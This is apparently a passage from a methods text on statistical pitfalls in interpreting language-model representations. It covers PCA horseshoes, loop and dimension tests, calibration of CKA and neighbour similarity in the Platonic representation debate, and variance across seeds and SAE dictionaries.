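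Diaconis and colleagues could explain each horseshoe by assuming that a party's members were evenly spaced along a line from left to right, with no circular structure. The bend arose because the analysis compressed large distances, using 1 − exp(−d) in place of the distance d. By this measure, a member at one end of the line differs only 1.6 times as much from someone at the far end as from someone in the middle, rather than twice as much. A straight line can't reproduce those distances, so the map must bend.

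They worked out the shape exactly for a long list of evenly spaced items. If x runs from 0 to 1 along the line, the first two components are approximately

sin(3.67(x − ½)) and cos(6.39(x − ½)),

apart from a constant and a scale factor. The first mostly rises from one end to the other, while the second rises to the middle and falls again. Plotting one against the other gives the horseshoe. By their formulas, the first component accounts for about 52% of the variance and the second for about 18%. A two-dimensional plot can therefore capture 70% of the variance and show a clean arch when the only hidden variable is position on a line.

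The later components are faster waves, and plotting two of them against each other can produce closed or self-crossing loops. Such wave patterns may explain the circle of years. Engels and colleagues usually plotted the second and third components because the first mainly showed how strongly the features were active. If these two are the slow waves of an ordered sequence, they will form an arch that can look like most of a circle.

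Small differences in timing can also produce loops. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* considers brain cells that all respond with the same bell-shaped signal z(t). The underlying data is one-dimensional. But if researchers record the cells in separate sessions, the response of cell i may be shifted by a small time τᵢ, and

aᵢz(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢz(t) + aᵢτᵢz′(t),

where aᵢ is the strength of the cell's response. The derivative z′(t) adds a second component. Both z and z′ start near zero and return to it, so plotting them against each other gives a closed loop. The same could happen in a language model if many coordinates peaked at slightly different years.

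Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, discuss a paper by Shinn on misleading patterns in neuroscience. They note that PCA finds directions with high variance, which needn't match the most intuitive explanation of the data.

To test for a loop, a researcher can use smooth random sequences as the null model. The simplest is a random walk, in which each value's vector is the previous value's vector plus independent noise. The typical distance between two vectors grows with the square root of the number of steps between them. If the vectors for 100 years followed a high-dimensional random walk, the years would be almost perfectly in order, and PCA would show an arch. Similar representations for nearby years are therefore enough to explain the order and the arch in GPT-2.

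A useful score for a loop is the distance between the first and last values divided by the average distance between neighbours. For the twelve months, this compares the gap between December and January with the other gaps. The score is 1 for an evenly spaced ring and about √11, or 3.3, for a high-dimensional random walk. For the seven weekdays, the random-walk value is about 2.4, and noise in the averages brings it closer to 1. A more realistic null model would match how quickly similarity declines with distance along the list in the real data. The researcher should estimate this decline from short gaps only, because December and January are eleven places apart in the list, and including that pair would build the loop into the null model.

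Comparing the variances of the first two components is another check. A perfect ring gives a sine and a cosine with equal variances, while in the model of Diaconis and colleagues the first variance is about three times the second.

The same mathematics helps explain why language models have these shapes. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) found that how often two months or two years appear near each other in text depends mainly on the time between them. This association falls off roughly exponentially, as similarity does in the model of voting. They proved that simple word embeddings, which learn only from such counts, should then arrange months in a closed loop and years in an open, rippled curve. They found these shapes in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in large language models.

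An arch of years is therefore a real feature of the representation, but it doesn't show that the model treats time as circular. The months do form a loop, but embeddings that can't do arithmetic have one too, so we don't need to suppose that the model built it for calendar arithmetic. That would make embeddings trained only on word counts a stricter baseline than a random network for testing claims that a language model has learned more than which words occur together.

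When Karkada and colleagues removed all sentences that mention two months, the loop persisted in embeddings with a moderate number of dimensions. They attribute this to the many other words that also vary with the time of year, which together carry enough information to place the months. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to other symmetries. Circles arise when the symmetry is cyclic, and the paper uses the same approach to explain why language models place celestial objects on a sphere.

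### Confidence sets for loops

Persistent homology detects loops without requiring the researcher to choose a plane to project the points onto. The researcher draws a ball around each point and gradually increases the radius. A loop appears when the balls first join into a ring and disappears when they fill the hole. The difference between the two radii is the loop's lifetime, and loops with longer lifetimes are less likely to be due to chance in where the points fell.

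For example, suppose the average activations for the seven weekdays are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1. Neighbouring averages are 0.87 apart, so the balls join when their radius is 0.43. They fill the hole when their radius is 1, so its lifetime is 0.57.

A confidence set relies on a stability result. If no point moves by more than c, the radii at which a long-lived loop appears and disappears each change by at most c. So if the researcher is 95% confident that all seven estimated averages are within c of the true ones, they can be at least 95% confident that any loop with a lifetime above 2c also exists among the true averages. For the weekdays, c must be less than 0.28 times the radius of the circle.

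This is hard to achieve in the full representation space. If activations have 4,096 coordinates, each with a variance of 1, an average over m independent contexts has an error of length about 64/√m. With 200 contexts the error is about 4.5, twice the 2.3 permitted for a circle of radius 8, and she would need more than 800 contexts for each day. But the bound is cautious, because independent noise in so many dimensions makes the distances between points more equal, which is more likely to hide a loop than to create one.

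She could instead find the circle's plane with separate data and project the averages onto it, which leaves only two coordinates of noise. With 20 contexts per day, all seven errors would be below about 0.7 with 95% confidence, which is easily small enough. But projection can bring distant points together, so an open curve may look closed. She should also check the gap between the first and last values in the full space.

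For a continuous concept such as dates, c must also cover the gaps between sampled values. Researchers can estimate these gaps by drawing smaller subsamples and measuring how far the remaining points are from them. This assumes that the points lie on the shape itself. Activations also vary with context, and one stray point can inflate c because c bounds the largest error. Averaging over contexts first reduces both problems.

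Neither Engels and colleagues nor Modell and colleagues gave a confidence set for their loops.

### How dimension estimates go wrong

Most estimates of intrinsic dimension rely on how quickly a point gains neighbours as the radius grows. On a flat sheet, doubling the radius quadruples the number of neighbours, and in d dimensions it multiplies the number by 2ᵈ. One common method uses only the distances r₁ and r₂ from each point to its two nearest neighbours. The logarithm of r₂/r₁ averages 1/d, so the estimate from n points is

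n/Σ ln(r₂/r₁).

The standard error of an estimated dimension d is about d/√n for n independent points, or 0.2 for a dimension of 20 and 10,000 points. An interval based on this formula would be narrow, but it would leave out several biases that are often much larger.

The method assumes that neighbours are close enough for the surface to look flat and the points evenly spread. In high dimensions, there are usually too few points for this to hold. If 1,000 points fill a 20-dimensional ball of radius 1, the nearest one to the centre is typically about 0.7 away. Most points are near the edge and have neighbours on only one side, which makes the estimate too low.

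If points lie near a curve with a little noise in every direction, the distances between nearest neighbours mainly reflect the noise, and the estimate is too high. At larger distances, the curve outweighs the noise and the estimate falls. The estimate therefore depends on the scale the researcher chooses.

Prompts from one template can produce almost identical activations, which can make the estimated dimension too low. Suppose the true dimension is 20, so the logarithm of r₂/r₁ averages 0.05. If a tenth of the prompts have a near-copy 100 times closer than their next neighbour, the logarithm for those prompts is about 4.6. This raises the overall average to about 0.5 and lowers the estimated dimension to about 2. Researchers can avoid this by keeping one prompt per template or ignoring neighbours from the same template.

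The estimated dimension of token embeddings can depend heavily on the scale at which it is measured. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, estimated the dimension around every token in four language models. In GPT-2, the median was 389 at small radii and 14 at larger ones. Neither number describes GPT-2's embeddings at every scale, so a paper that reported only one could mislead its readers.

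In Llemma 7B, a model trained for mathematics, the median estimated dimension at small radii was 4,096, the same as the number of coordinates. Taken literally, the number of neighbours would grow from one to the entire vocabulary of 32,016 tokens while the radius grew by about 0.25%. The estimate shows that nearby tokens are almost equally far away, as random vectors would be, but it isn't evidence that 32,016 points fill a 4,096-dimensional space.

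A researcher can check a dimension estimate by applying the same method to Gaussian data with the same covariance and number of points. If the method gives 20 for both the real and the Gaussian data, the estimate is not evidence that the real data lie on a curved 20-dimensional surface. Reporting the estimate at several scales would show how much it depends on scale.

### Do token embeddings form a manifold?

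A manifold is a smooth curve, surface or higher-dimensional equivalent, with the same dimension everywhere. To test whether token embeddings fit this description, Robinson and colleagues counted the tokens within a given radius of each token and plotted the logarithm of that count against the logarithm of the radius. Near any point of a manifold, the plot should be a straight line whose slope is the dimension, so a significant change in slope is evidence that the embeddings don't form a manifold.

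They also tested a looser hypothesis, which they call the fiber bundle hypothesis. It allows shapes such as a long, narrow strip, which looks two-dimensional up close and one-dimensional at distances greater than its width. Under this hypothesis, the slope may fall as the radius grows but shouldn't rise, so they reject it only if the slope rises.

They rejected the manifold hypothesis for tokens with a p-value below 0.001. They describe the smallest p-values in their results table as "accounting for multiple testing" but don't name the method. The method matters because each model has tens of thousands of tokens. The next table compares the number of rejections with the number expected by chance if they didn't correct the threshold for the number of tokens. Its last column counts the listed p-values that would pass a Bonferroni correction at 5% within each model.

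| Model | Tokens | Manifold rejections | Expected by chance | Pass Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 50 | 2 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 32 | 3 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 32 | 1 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 50 | 1 |

If Robinson and colleagues had already corrected the p-values for the number of tokens, nearly all 195 rejections would be convincing. If they corrected only for the tests on each token, or not at all, most could be false alarms. Seven tokens would still pass, which is enough to reject the claim that every token has a smooth neighbourhood, provided that the individual p-values are accurate. Seven rejections would be much weaker support for their statement that the test rejects the hypothesis "frequently", since even 68 tokens are only 0.14% of GPT-2's vocabulary.

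The looser hypothesis failed for 19 tokens in GPT-2, three in Mistral, one in Llemma and none in Pythia. Only one of these 23 failures, for the word fragment "Xan" in GPT-2, would remain significant after the same Bonferroni correction.

Llemma and Mistral have the same vocabulary, but their lists of irregular tokens barely overlap. Robinson and colleagues take this as a sign that training shapes the embeddings differently in each model, but the lists would also barely overlap if most of the rejections were due to chance. Repeating the test on simulated points from a smooth surface, with the same number of points and coordinates, would show how many false rejections it produces.

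The estimated dimension also varies widely between tokens. In GPT-2, the middle half of the small-radius estimates runs from 20 to 531. This variation is a separate argument against a single manifold, but it needs the same simulation, because local estimates also vary on a true manifold, especially when the dimension is high and neighbours are far away.

A rejection means that the surroundings of a token are either not smooth or too sharply curved for the range of distances tested. For instance, the surface might come to a point there, or two parts of it might meet. Robinson and colleagues chose the range by inspecting plots for a random sample of tokens and acknowledge that the true limit could be smaller, in which case a rejection might reflect only strong curvature. If the test doesn't reject, that isn't evidence that the token's surroundings are smooth.

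The test also concerns the vectors that a model looks up before its first layer, so it doesn't directly contradict a claim about one concept in a later layer, such as the curve of years. Bernas and colleagues, who cite these rejections, still assume that small groups of related tokens lie near a manifold. That assumption could still hold for most of the vocabulary despite a few dozen irregular tokens, but the test can't confirm it.

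## Comparing the representation spaces of different models

Researchers need a null model to test a claim that two models share a geometry, just as they do for a claim that one model's representations contain a loop or curve. The usual similarity scores run from 0 to 1, but unrelated models can score as high as 0.8 on one of the most popular. Correcting for this has changed how researchers interpret the best-known evidence that models converge.

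### Two similarity scores

Separately trained models don't share coordinates, so researchers run both models on the same n inputs and compare how each model arranges them. To compare a vision model with a language model, they use captioned images and treat each image-caption pair as one input.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares inner products between inputs. Let X have one row of activations per input from one model, and let Y have the same for the other model, with the mean of each column subtracted. Linear CKA is

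‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared entries of M. The score is 1 if one set of activations is a rotated and rescaled copy of the other.

The mutual nearest-neighbour score ignores the sizes of distances. For each input, the researcher lists the k nearest other inputs in each model and computes the share that appear on both lists. The score is the average of these shares. With k = 10, an input whose two lists have three entries in common has a share of 0.3.

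### The chance level of CKA

Suppose two unrelated models each have d coordinates, and every entry of X and Y is independent noise with mean 0 and variance 1.

XᵀY has d² entries, each a sum of n products with mean 0 and variance 1. The square of each entry therefore averages n, and ‖XᵀY‖² is about nd². XᵀX has d diagonal entries close to n, whose squares add up to n²d, and about d² other entries, whose squares add up to about nd². So ‖XᵀX‖² is about nd(n + d), as is ‖YᵀY‖², and

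CKA ≈ nd² / [nd(n + d)] = d/(n + d).

The neighbour score has a much lower chance level. If the models are unrelated, each of the other n − 1 inputs is equally likely to be on the second model's list, so the expected overlap is k/(n − 1). With k = 10 and 1,024 inputs, that is about 0.01 for a model of any width.

| Coordinates d | Chance CKA, 1,024 inputs | Chance CKA, 16,384 inputs |
|---|---|---|
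| 256 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 8,192 | 0.89 | 0.33 |

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, call this the width confounder, because width alone makes models look more alike. It also inflates the CKA of related models. If the CKA would be 0.25 with unlimited inputs, the same calculation gives about (0.25n + d)/(n + d) for n inputs and d coordinates. With 1,024 inputs and 4,096 coordinates, that is 0.85, barely above the 0.80 for unrelated models.

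Real activations usually have a lower chance level, because a few directions carry most of their variance. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact average of CKA over all random re-pairings of the inputs. This average is the geometric mean of the two models' participation ratios, computed on the same inputs, divided by n − 1. For pure noise, it reduces to d/(n + d). If both participation ratios are 50, the chance level with 1,024 inputs is only 0.05. Layers of the same model can therefore have very different chance levels, which matters when researchers search over layers.

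### Removing the bias

CKA's numerator can also be written as a sum over pairs of inputs i and j, where each term is the inner product of the two inputs in one model times their inner product in the other. When i and j are the same input, the term is a product of squared lengths, so it is always positive. In the noise example there are n such terms, each about d², and their total of about nd² accounts for the entire chance score.

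Bias-corrected CKA leaves these terms out of the numerator and the denominator, with small adjustments for subtracting the column means. Its average over random re-pairings is exactly zero. In the example of related models, it would average about 0.25 at any width. Individual values can be negative, and clipping them to zero would bring back some of the bias.

Gröger and colleagues used simulated data to compare two published corrections with their own permutation method, described below. The debiased CKA that Murphy and colleagues proposed in 2024 closely matched the permutation method. An estimator that Chun and colleagues published in 2025, for cases where researchers have sampled only some of the neurons as well as some of the inputs, gave much higher values when the models shared a signal. Gröger and colleagues attribute this to the independent coordinates in their simulation, which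 lacked the dependence that the estimator is designed to correct. The choice of correction depends on the estimand. Someone who has recorded every coordinate of a layer needs to correct only for the limited number of inputs, while a neuroscientist who has recorded 200 neurons out of millions also has to consider the limited number of neurons.

### Searching over layers

Nobody knows in advance which layer of a language model should match which layer of a vision model, so researchers often compute the similarity score for every pair of layers and report the highest. Models with 24 and 32 layers have 768 pairs, and the highest of 768 independent scores would be about three standard deviations above their average. Deeper models have more pairs and therefore more chances for a high score, an effect Gröger and colleagues call the depth confounder.

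The search has little effect on the neighbour score. If inputs behaved independently, the score's standard deviation under random pairing would be about 0.001 with 1,024 inputs, so the search would raise the chance level from about 0.010 to 0.013. The search can distort CKA more, because it may select the layers with the highest chance level.

Gröger and colleagues correct for width and depth together by permutation:

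1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and take the maximum, T.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one model, so that each image is paired with a random caption. Apply the same shuffle to all of that model's layers.
3. Recompute every layer pair and take the maximum again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 200 times. The threshold τ is the 95th percentile of all the maxima, including T.
5. Report (T − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if T is below τ.

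The p-value is calculated with the same add-one formula used for other simulated null models. If T is 0.85 and τ is 0.80, the calibrated score is 0.05/0.20 = 0.25, which equals the true CKA in the earlier example. They agree this closely because both models in that example have the same effective dimension. By a similar calculation, the calibrated score is somewhat too low when the effective dimensions differ.

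Using one shuffle for all layers matters because neighbouring layers of a model have similar activations, so their scores rise and fall together. A single shuffle removes the correspondence between the two models while preserving the relationships between layers within each model. With a separate shuffle for each layer, the null scores would be closer to independent and their maximum would usually be too high, so the calibration would correct too much. Calibrating each layer pair separately and then taking the maximum corrects too little. In simulations with unrelated models, it still gave higher scores to deeper models, whereas calibrating the maximum did not.

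### The Platonic hypothesis after calibration

Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis in 2024. They argued that as networks grow and learn from more data, their representations converge towards a shared statistical model of reality, whether they are trained on images, text or something else. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real objects. On this view, images and text are like shadows of the same world, and a good enough model of either would recover the same structure. The main evidence was that more capable language models shared more nearest neighbours with vision models. Huh et al. found only a weak trend in CKA, a global similarity score, but later work by others also reported convergence on global scores.

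Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with calibration. They used the same 1,024 images with captions from Wikipedia and compared 12 language models from three families with 17 vision models from five, for a total of 204 pairs. The models had between 0.19 and 8 coordinates per input. If activations were pure noise, CKA would be about 0.16 at the low end of that range and 0.89 at the high end. They computed the correlation between each similarity score and the language models' capability ranking, before and after calibration.

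| Score | Correlation with capability, raw | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Bias-corrected CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The global scores lost much or all of their trend, but the neighbour scores kept theirs. A version of CKA that responds mainly to distances between close neighbours showed no alignment after calibration. So the models' representations seemed to grow more similar in which inputs are neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours are.

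Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a narrower claim, the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, that networks converge to shared local neighbourhood relationships. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis. It is narrower because models that agree on all distances must also agree on neighbours, but the reverse does not hold. They found the same pattern with videos and text, although the trend was clear only for the larger video models.

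Gröger and colleagues report no confidence intervals for the correlations. All 204 pairs use the same 12 language models, so for a claim about language models in general the sample size is closer to 12 than to 204. By the textbook formula, a correlation of 0.45 among 12 models has a 95% interval from about −0.17 to 0.81. That range includes both no trend and a strong trend, so their claim that the trend in CKA "disappears" is too strong. The drop from 0.86 to 0.45 is more convincing than either number alone because it compares the same models before and after calibration. But the size of the drop depends on the models: on a subset with only the DINOv2 family of vision models, the correlation for linear CKA (listed under an older name, the RV coefficient) fell from 0.92 to 0.31.

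### Does "local" mean local?

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, question the neighbour score that held up after calibration. With only 1,024 inputs, an image's ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1% of a small and varied collection, and some have little to do with the image. Two models may pick the same neighbours because nothing closer is available. In a larger collection, the vision model might pick cars photographed from the same angle, while the language model picks captions about the same make of car.

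Koepke and colleagues kept the same 1,024 queries and searched for neighbours in larger collections. For one vision model, DINOv2, and one language model, OpenLLaMA, the score with k = 10 fell from 0.135 with 1,024 candidates to 0.008 with 15 million. Scores for pairs of models trained on the same kind of data stayed stable as the collection grew. The cross-modal score also stayed stable when k was fixed at 1% of the collection. Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and text models share broad categories but arrange the items within a category differently. They think the local agreement that survived calibration and the global agreement that vanished both reflect this coarse overlap.

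Correcting for chance doesn't settle this disagreement. With 15 million candidates, the overlap expected by chance is below one in a million, so an overlap of 0.008 is statistically significant by a wide margin. But more than 99% of the neighbours in one model are still not neighbours in the other.

With a fixed k, the neighbour score does not estimate a fixed quantity. As the collection grows, the k nearest neighbours get closer, and the score measures agreement at an ever finer scale. If k is a fixed percentage of the collection, the scale stays the same and the score can converge to a population value. Shi and colleagues computed the score on sets of 256 to 16,384 captioned photographs. With k = 10, the median score for vision–language pairs fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 as the sets grew, but it hardly changed for pairs of small language models that differ only in their training seed. Scores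 for k = 10 and k = 100 agreed to within 4% when k was the same share of the set. A paper that reports this score should therefore give k and the collection size n, and preferably show results for several values of k/n.

### Is global convergence ruled out?

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* challenges the word "local" with evidence of agreement across the whole dataset. It compares models' minimum spanning trees, which connect all the inputs with the shortest possible total length of links. The share of links that two models have in common still rose with capability after the same calibration. The trend flattened when the score also required the lengths of shared links to match, and at a moderately strict setting, only about 6% of the original agreement was left.

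But spanning trees depend heavily on local structure. Shi and colleagues prove that, barring ties, the tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. In their vision–language pairs, these links made up about 88% of the links the two trees shared. The tree score therefore mostly repeats the neighbour score with k = 1, which helps explain its correlation of 0.97 with the k = 10 neighbour score across the 204 pairs. The trees' other links overlapped more than expected by chance in nearly all pairs, but Shi and colleagues couldn't establish whether that overlap grows with model size.

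They also argue that calibrating a maximum can remove a real trend in CKA. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every layer pair of a small model has a chance level of 0.05 and the best raw score is 0.30. The calibrated score is 0.25/0.95, or 0.26. In a larger model, the best layer pair scores 0.40, also with a chance level of 0.05, but another layer spreads its variance over many dimensions and has a chance level of 0.35. That layer sets the threshold for the maximum, so the calibrated score is 0.05/0.65, or 0.08. Calibrating the best layer pair alone would have given 0.37. The permutation test is still valid, because an unrelated model could reach 0.35 through the high-dimensional layer, but the calibrated scores of the two models are not comparable.

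The next table shows how calibration changed the rank correlation between language-model size and maximum CKA in four families, averaged over vision models.

| Language-model family | Raw trend | Calibrated trend |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend remained only in Pythia, where the raw score grew faster than the threshold. When Shi and colleagues instead fixed the layer in advance at the middle or end of each model, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

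These results are better evidence that the procedure matters than that global convergence is real. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, and three models fall into perfect order by chance one time in six. The two papers also report different results for bias-corrected CKA, whose chance level is zero in every layer. Calibration changed its trend by at most 0.06 for Shi and colleagues but lowered it from 0.65 to −0.01 for Gröger and colleagues. One paper measures the trend by ranking sizes within a family and the other by pooling all the families, but it isn't clear that this explains the whole gap.

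Even after calibration, results can depend on preprocessing. The standard procedure clips unusually large activation values before scaling each vector to length 1. Without clipping, the trends for BLOOMZ at middle depth reversed, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for the neighbour score. The Aristotelian hypothesis relies on the neighbour score's trend, so it may also be sensitive to this choice.

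### From a test to an interval

The permutation test checks whether two models are related at all. In Gröger and colleagues' study, all 204 pairs passed at the 5% level on both CKA and the neighbour score. Most had a p-value of about 0.002, the lowest possible with 500 shuffles. This isn't surprising, since almost any two competent models will represent two pictures of dogs as more alike than a picture of a dog and a picture of a bridge.

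With enough inputs, even a trivial similarity can be statistically significant. For 1,024 inputs, the formulas of Shi and colleagues give bias-corrected CKA a standard deviation of 0.0014 over random re-pairings. A score of 0.01 would be about seven standard deviations from zero, but few people would say that two models with that score share a geometry. Calibration adjusts the zero of the score, but the result is still a point estimate and needs an interval.

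The ordinary bootstrap doesn't provide one. When a researcher redraws 1,024 inputs with replacement, each drawn input has on average one duplicate elsewhere in the sample. Duplicates are nearest neighbours in both models, which raises a neighbour score of 0.135 to about 0.22. Duplicates also inflate CKA. In the noise example with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 coordinates, the average bootstrap score would be about 0.67, compared with the original chance level of 0.50.

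For bias-corrected CKA, a jackknife over sampling units should work better. For the neighbour score, the researcher can draw random halves of the inputs without replacement and halve k to keep k/n the same. The standard deviation of the score across halves is a rough standard error for the full set. The researcher should choose the layers beforehand or using other inputs. Such an interval includes uncertainty from the choice of inputs but not from the choice of models, which is probably the larger source of uncertainty for a trend with capability.

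**Grouped inputs.** The permutation test assumes that inputs are exchangeable, meaning that under the null hypothesis every re-pairing is as likely as the real one. Groups of similar inputs break this assumption. Suppose the 1,024 images are 128 scenes photographed eight times each, with a separate caption for every photograph. If both models place the photographs or captions of a scene close together, at least seven of each input's ten nearest neighbours will be the same in both. The score will be at least 0.70, even if the models arrange the scenes in unrelated ways. Shuffling all the inputs gives a chance level of 0.01, so a score of 0.70 looks like extraordinary agreement.

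Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted permutations for such data. Shuffling whole scenes, keeping each scene's eight inputs together, would give a chance level of about 0.70 and test whether the models represent the relationships between scenes similarly. Shuffling only within scenes would test whether they represent the differences between photographs of the same scene similarly. Prompts that share a template also need restricted permutations.

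### Models as points

For claims about models in general, the model is the sampling unit, so a coordinate vector for each model is useful. The data kernel perspective space provides one, which has to be estimated from the model's answers to a set of queries. Because the method uses only outputs, two models could have the same coordinates but completely different activations. It therefore can't support a claim that models share an internal geometry, but it works for proprietary models whose activations are not public.

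The construction has four steps:

1. Ask each of n models the same m queries, r times each.
2. Turn every answer into a vector with a separate embedding model, and average the r vectors for each query. Each model now has a table with one row per query.
3. Measure the distance between two models by subtracting one table from the other, adding up the squared entries, taking the square root and dividing by m.
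4. Use multidimensional scaling on these distances to place the n models in a low-dimensional space.

As with other latent positions, rotating, reflecting or shifting the whole configuration changes nothing.

*Consistent estimation of generative model representations in the data kernel perspective space* (Acharyya, Trosset and colleagues, 2024) proves consistency in three settings. The number of repeated answers per query grows in all three, while the other sample sizes vary: the numbers of models and queries stay fixed, only the number of queries grows, or both grow. The main condition is that the variance of a model's embedded answers, averaged over queries and divided by the number of repeats, goes to zero. The distances between estimated points then approach the distances between the true points, at least along a subsequence of sample sizes. Convergence may be limited to a subsequence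 because multidimensional scaling can have several equally good solutions.

If the embedded answers have bounded norm, the square root in step 3 grows no faster than √m, so dividing it by m shrinks every distance to zero as the number of queries grows. Dividing by √m avoids this, and the same condition on the variance is still sufficient. For a fixed set of queries, the choice of divisor only rescales the distances.

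Repeating each query matters because noise inflates these distances, just as it inflates the distances between class centres. Adding more queries doesn't remove this bias, but two answers per query would be enough for a split-half correction.

These theorems do not give intervals. Acharyya and colleagues call consistency a minimum requirement and leave the distribution of the errors to future work. In their simulations with a fixed set of models, adding new queries seemed to reduce the error more than repeating the same ones.

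*Statistical inference on black-box generative models in the data kernel perspective space* (Helm, Acharyya and colleagues, 2024) extends the results to prediction. Suppose a researcher knows some property of a few models, such as how toxic their answers are, and wants to predict it for others. A prediction rule that is consistent when trained on the models' true positions stays consistent when trained on estimated ones, as the numbers of models, queries and repeats all grow. A researcher could in principle also compare two families of models by using two-sample tests on their latent positions.

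In one experiment, Helm and colleagues fine-tuned 50 copies of Llama-2-7B-Chat on 500 questions and answers each. For 25 of the copies, the training data included some material on politics and government, which stood in for sensitive information. They placed the 50 models in the space using ten queries and found the line along which the two groups were best separated. With queries about politics, a model's position along this line had a Kendall correlation of 0.42 with the amount of sensitive material in its training data (p < 0.01). With queries on unrelated topics, the correlation was 0.08 (p = 0.57).

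The p-values match a calculation on the 25 models that had seen sensitive material. With so few models, each correlation has a standard error of roughly 0.14. The difference of 0.34 is about 1.7 standard errors if we treat the correlations as independent, so this comparison alone doesn't establish that the choice of queries mattered. Stronger evidence comes from classification, which Helm and colleagues repeated with many random sets of queries. Ten queries about politics identified the models with sensitive training data about as well as 50 unrelated queries did. The models' positions therefore depend on the queries, and a claim about those positions should specify the population of queries as well as the population of models. The models here are copies of one chatbot with different fine-tuning data, a much narrower population than language models in general.

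## Repeating the analysis across seeds, dictionaries and datasets

An interval computed by resampling prompts doesn't account for variation in anything held fixed across the resamples, such as the trained model, the sparse autoencoder, the layer and the preprocessing. To find out how much each of these affects the result, a researcher has to repeat the step that produced or selected it.

### Three kinds of repeat

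Retraining the model with a new seed takes the most compute. It changes the initial weights and usually the order of the training data, and it is necessary for claims meant to hold for any model trained this way. Refitting the dictionary or probe on the same model takes less compute. This matters even for a claim about a single model if it concerns particular SAE features, because another seed may give a different dictionary for the same activations.

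A researcher can also change the dataset or a choice in the analysis, such as the layer, the similarity score or whether to clip large activations. Averaging over seeds and computing a standard error makes sense because seeds are random draws. Layers and similarity scores are not, so an average over the options a researcher thought of has no clear meaning, and it is better to show the result under each option.

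### An interval from three seeds

Suppose a researcher trains three models that differ only in their seed and compares each with the same set of human similarity ratings. The scores are 0.62, 0.70 and 0.66. Their average is 0.66 and their standard deviation is 0.04, so the standard error is 0.04/√3 = 0.023. The multiplier on the standard error is 4.30 rather than 1.96 because three scores give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. The 95% interval is 0.66 ± 0.10, or 0.56 to 0.76.

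| Seeds | Multiplier | Half-width if the standard deviation stays at 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.71 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 4.30 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.03 |

Going from three seeds to five halves the width of the interval, mostly because the multiplier falls. The last two rows are only a planning guide, because three scores are too few to estimate the spread precisely. The 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 0.02 to 0.25.

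### Splitting the variance

Now suppose the score also depends on an SAE, and the researcher fits several dictionaries to each model. Each score is then the overall mean plus an effect of the model, an effect of the dictionary and an error from the choice of prompts. With a models, b dictionaries per model and fresh prompts for each dictionary, the variance of the overall average is

V(model)/a + V(dictionary)/(ab) + V(prompts)/(ab).

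Suppose three training runs of a model have average scores of 0.62, 0.70 and 0.66, each over four dictionaries, and scores from the same run have a standard deviation of 0.05. The variance of the three averages is 0.0016. Dictionaries and prompts account for 0.05²/4, or about 0.0006, of this. The remaining 0.0010 comes from differences between the trained models and corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.03. In this example, refitting the dictionary on new prompts therefore changes a score more than retraining the model does.

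Spending the whole budget on dictionaries would still be a mistake. With these variances, the standard error for a claim about models in general is 0.034 with 20 dictionaries on one model, but 0.026 with one dictionary on each of five models. The researcher with 20 dictionaries would also underestimate the standard error as 0.05/√20, or 0.011, because data from one model can't show how much models differ.

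Researchers usually run the same prompts through every model. Part of the error from the choice of prompts is then the same in every score, so it doesn't appear in the spread between seeds. To include it, they can resample the prompt templates, recompute the overall average each time, and add the variance of those averages to the variance from seeds.

### How many SAE features recur

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same data and changed only the seed. In dictionaries of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, 30% of the features in one run had a counterpart in the other. For Pythia-160M, with dictionaries of about 33,000 features, the share was 42%. They then trained seven more dictionaries for Pythia, and about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary still appeared in none of the other eight.

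*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) estimates how often each feature recurs across 96 dictionaries for GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. Each feature was checked against the 95 other runs, so its estimated recurrence rate has a standard error of at most 0.05. About half the features recurred in at least 95% of runs, and 8% to 10% recurred in at most 5%. These unstable features were active less often than stable ones, and removing them worsened the reconstruction only slightly. Many responded to fragments of words, such as "Tor" at the start of a word.

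Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, compared two seeds at each of three dictionary widths, using text embeddings from a Gemini model. The share of features with a match fell from 91.8% with 512 features to 87.0% with 4,096 and 54.5% with 32,768. The number of matched features rose from 470 to 3,564 and then 17,856. Width may not be the only cause of the falling share, because the largest dictionary also used twice as many active features per input, and Paulo and Belrose found that this lowers agreement too.

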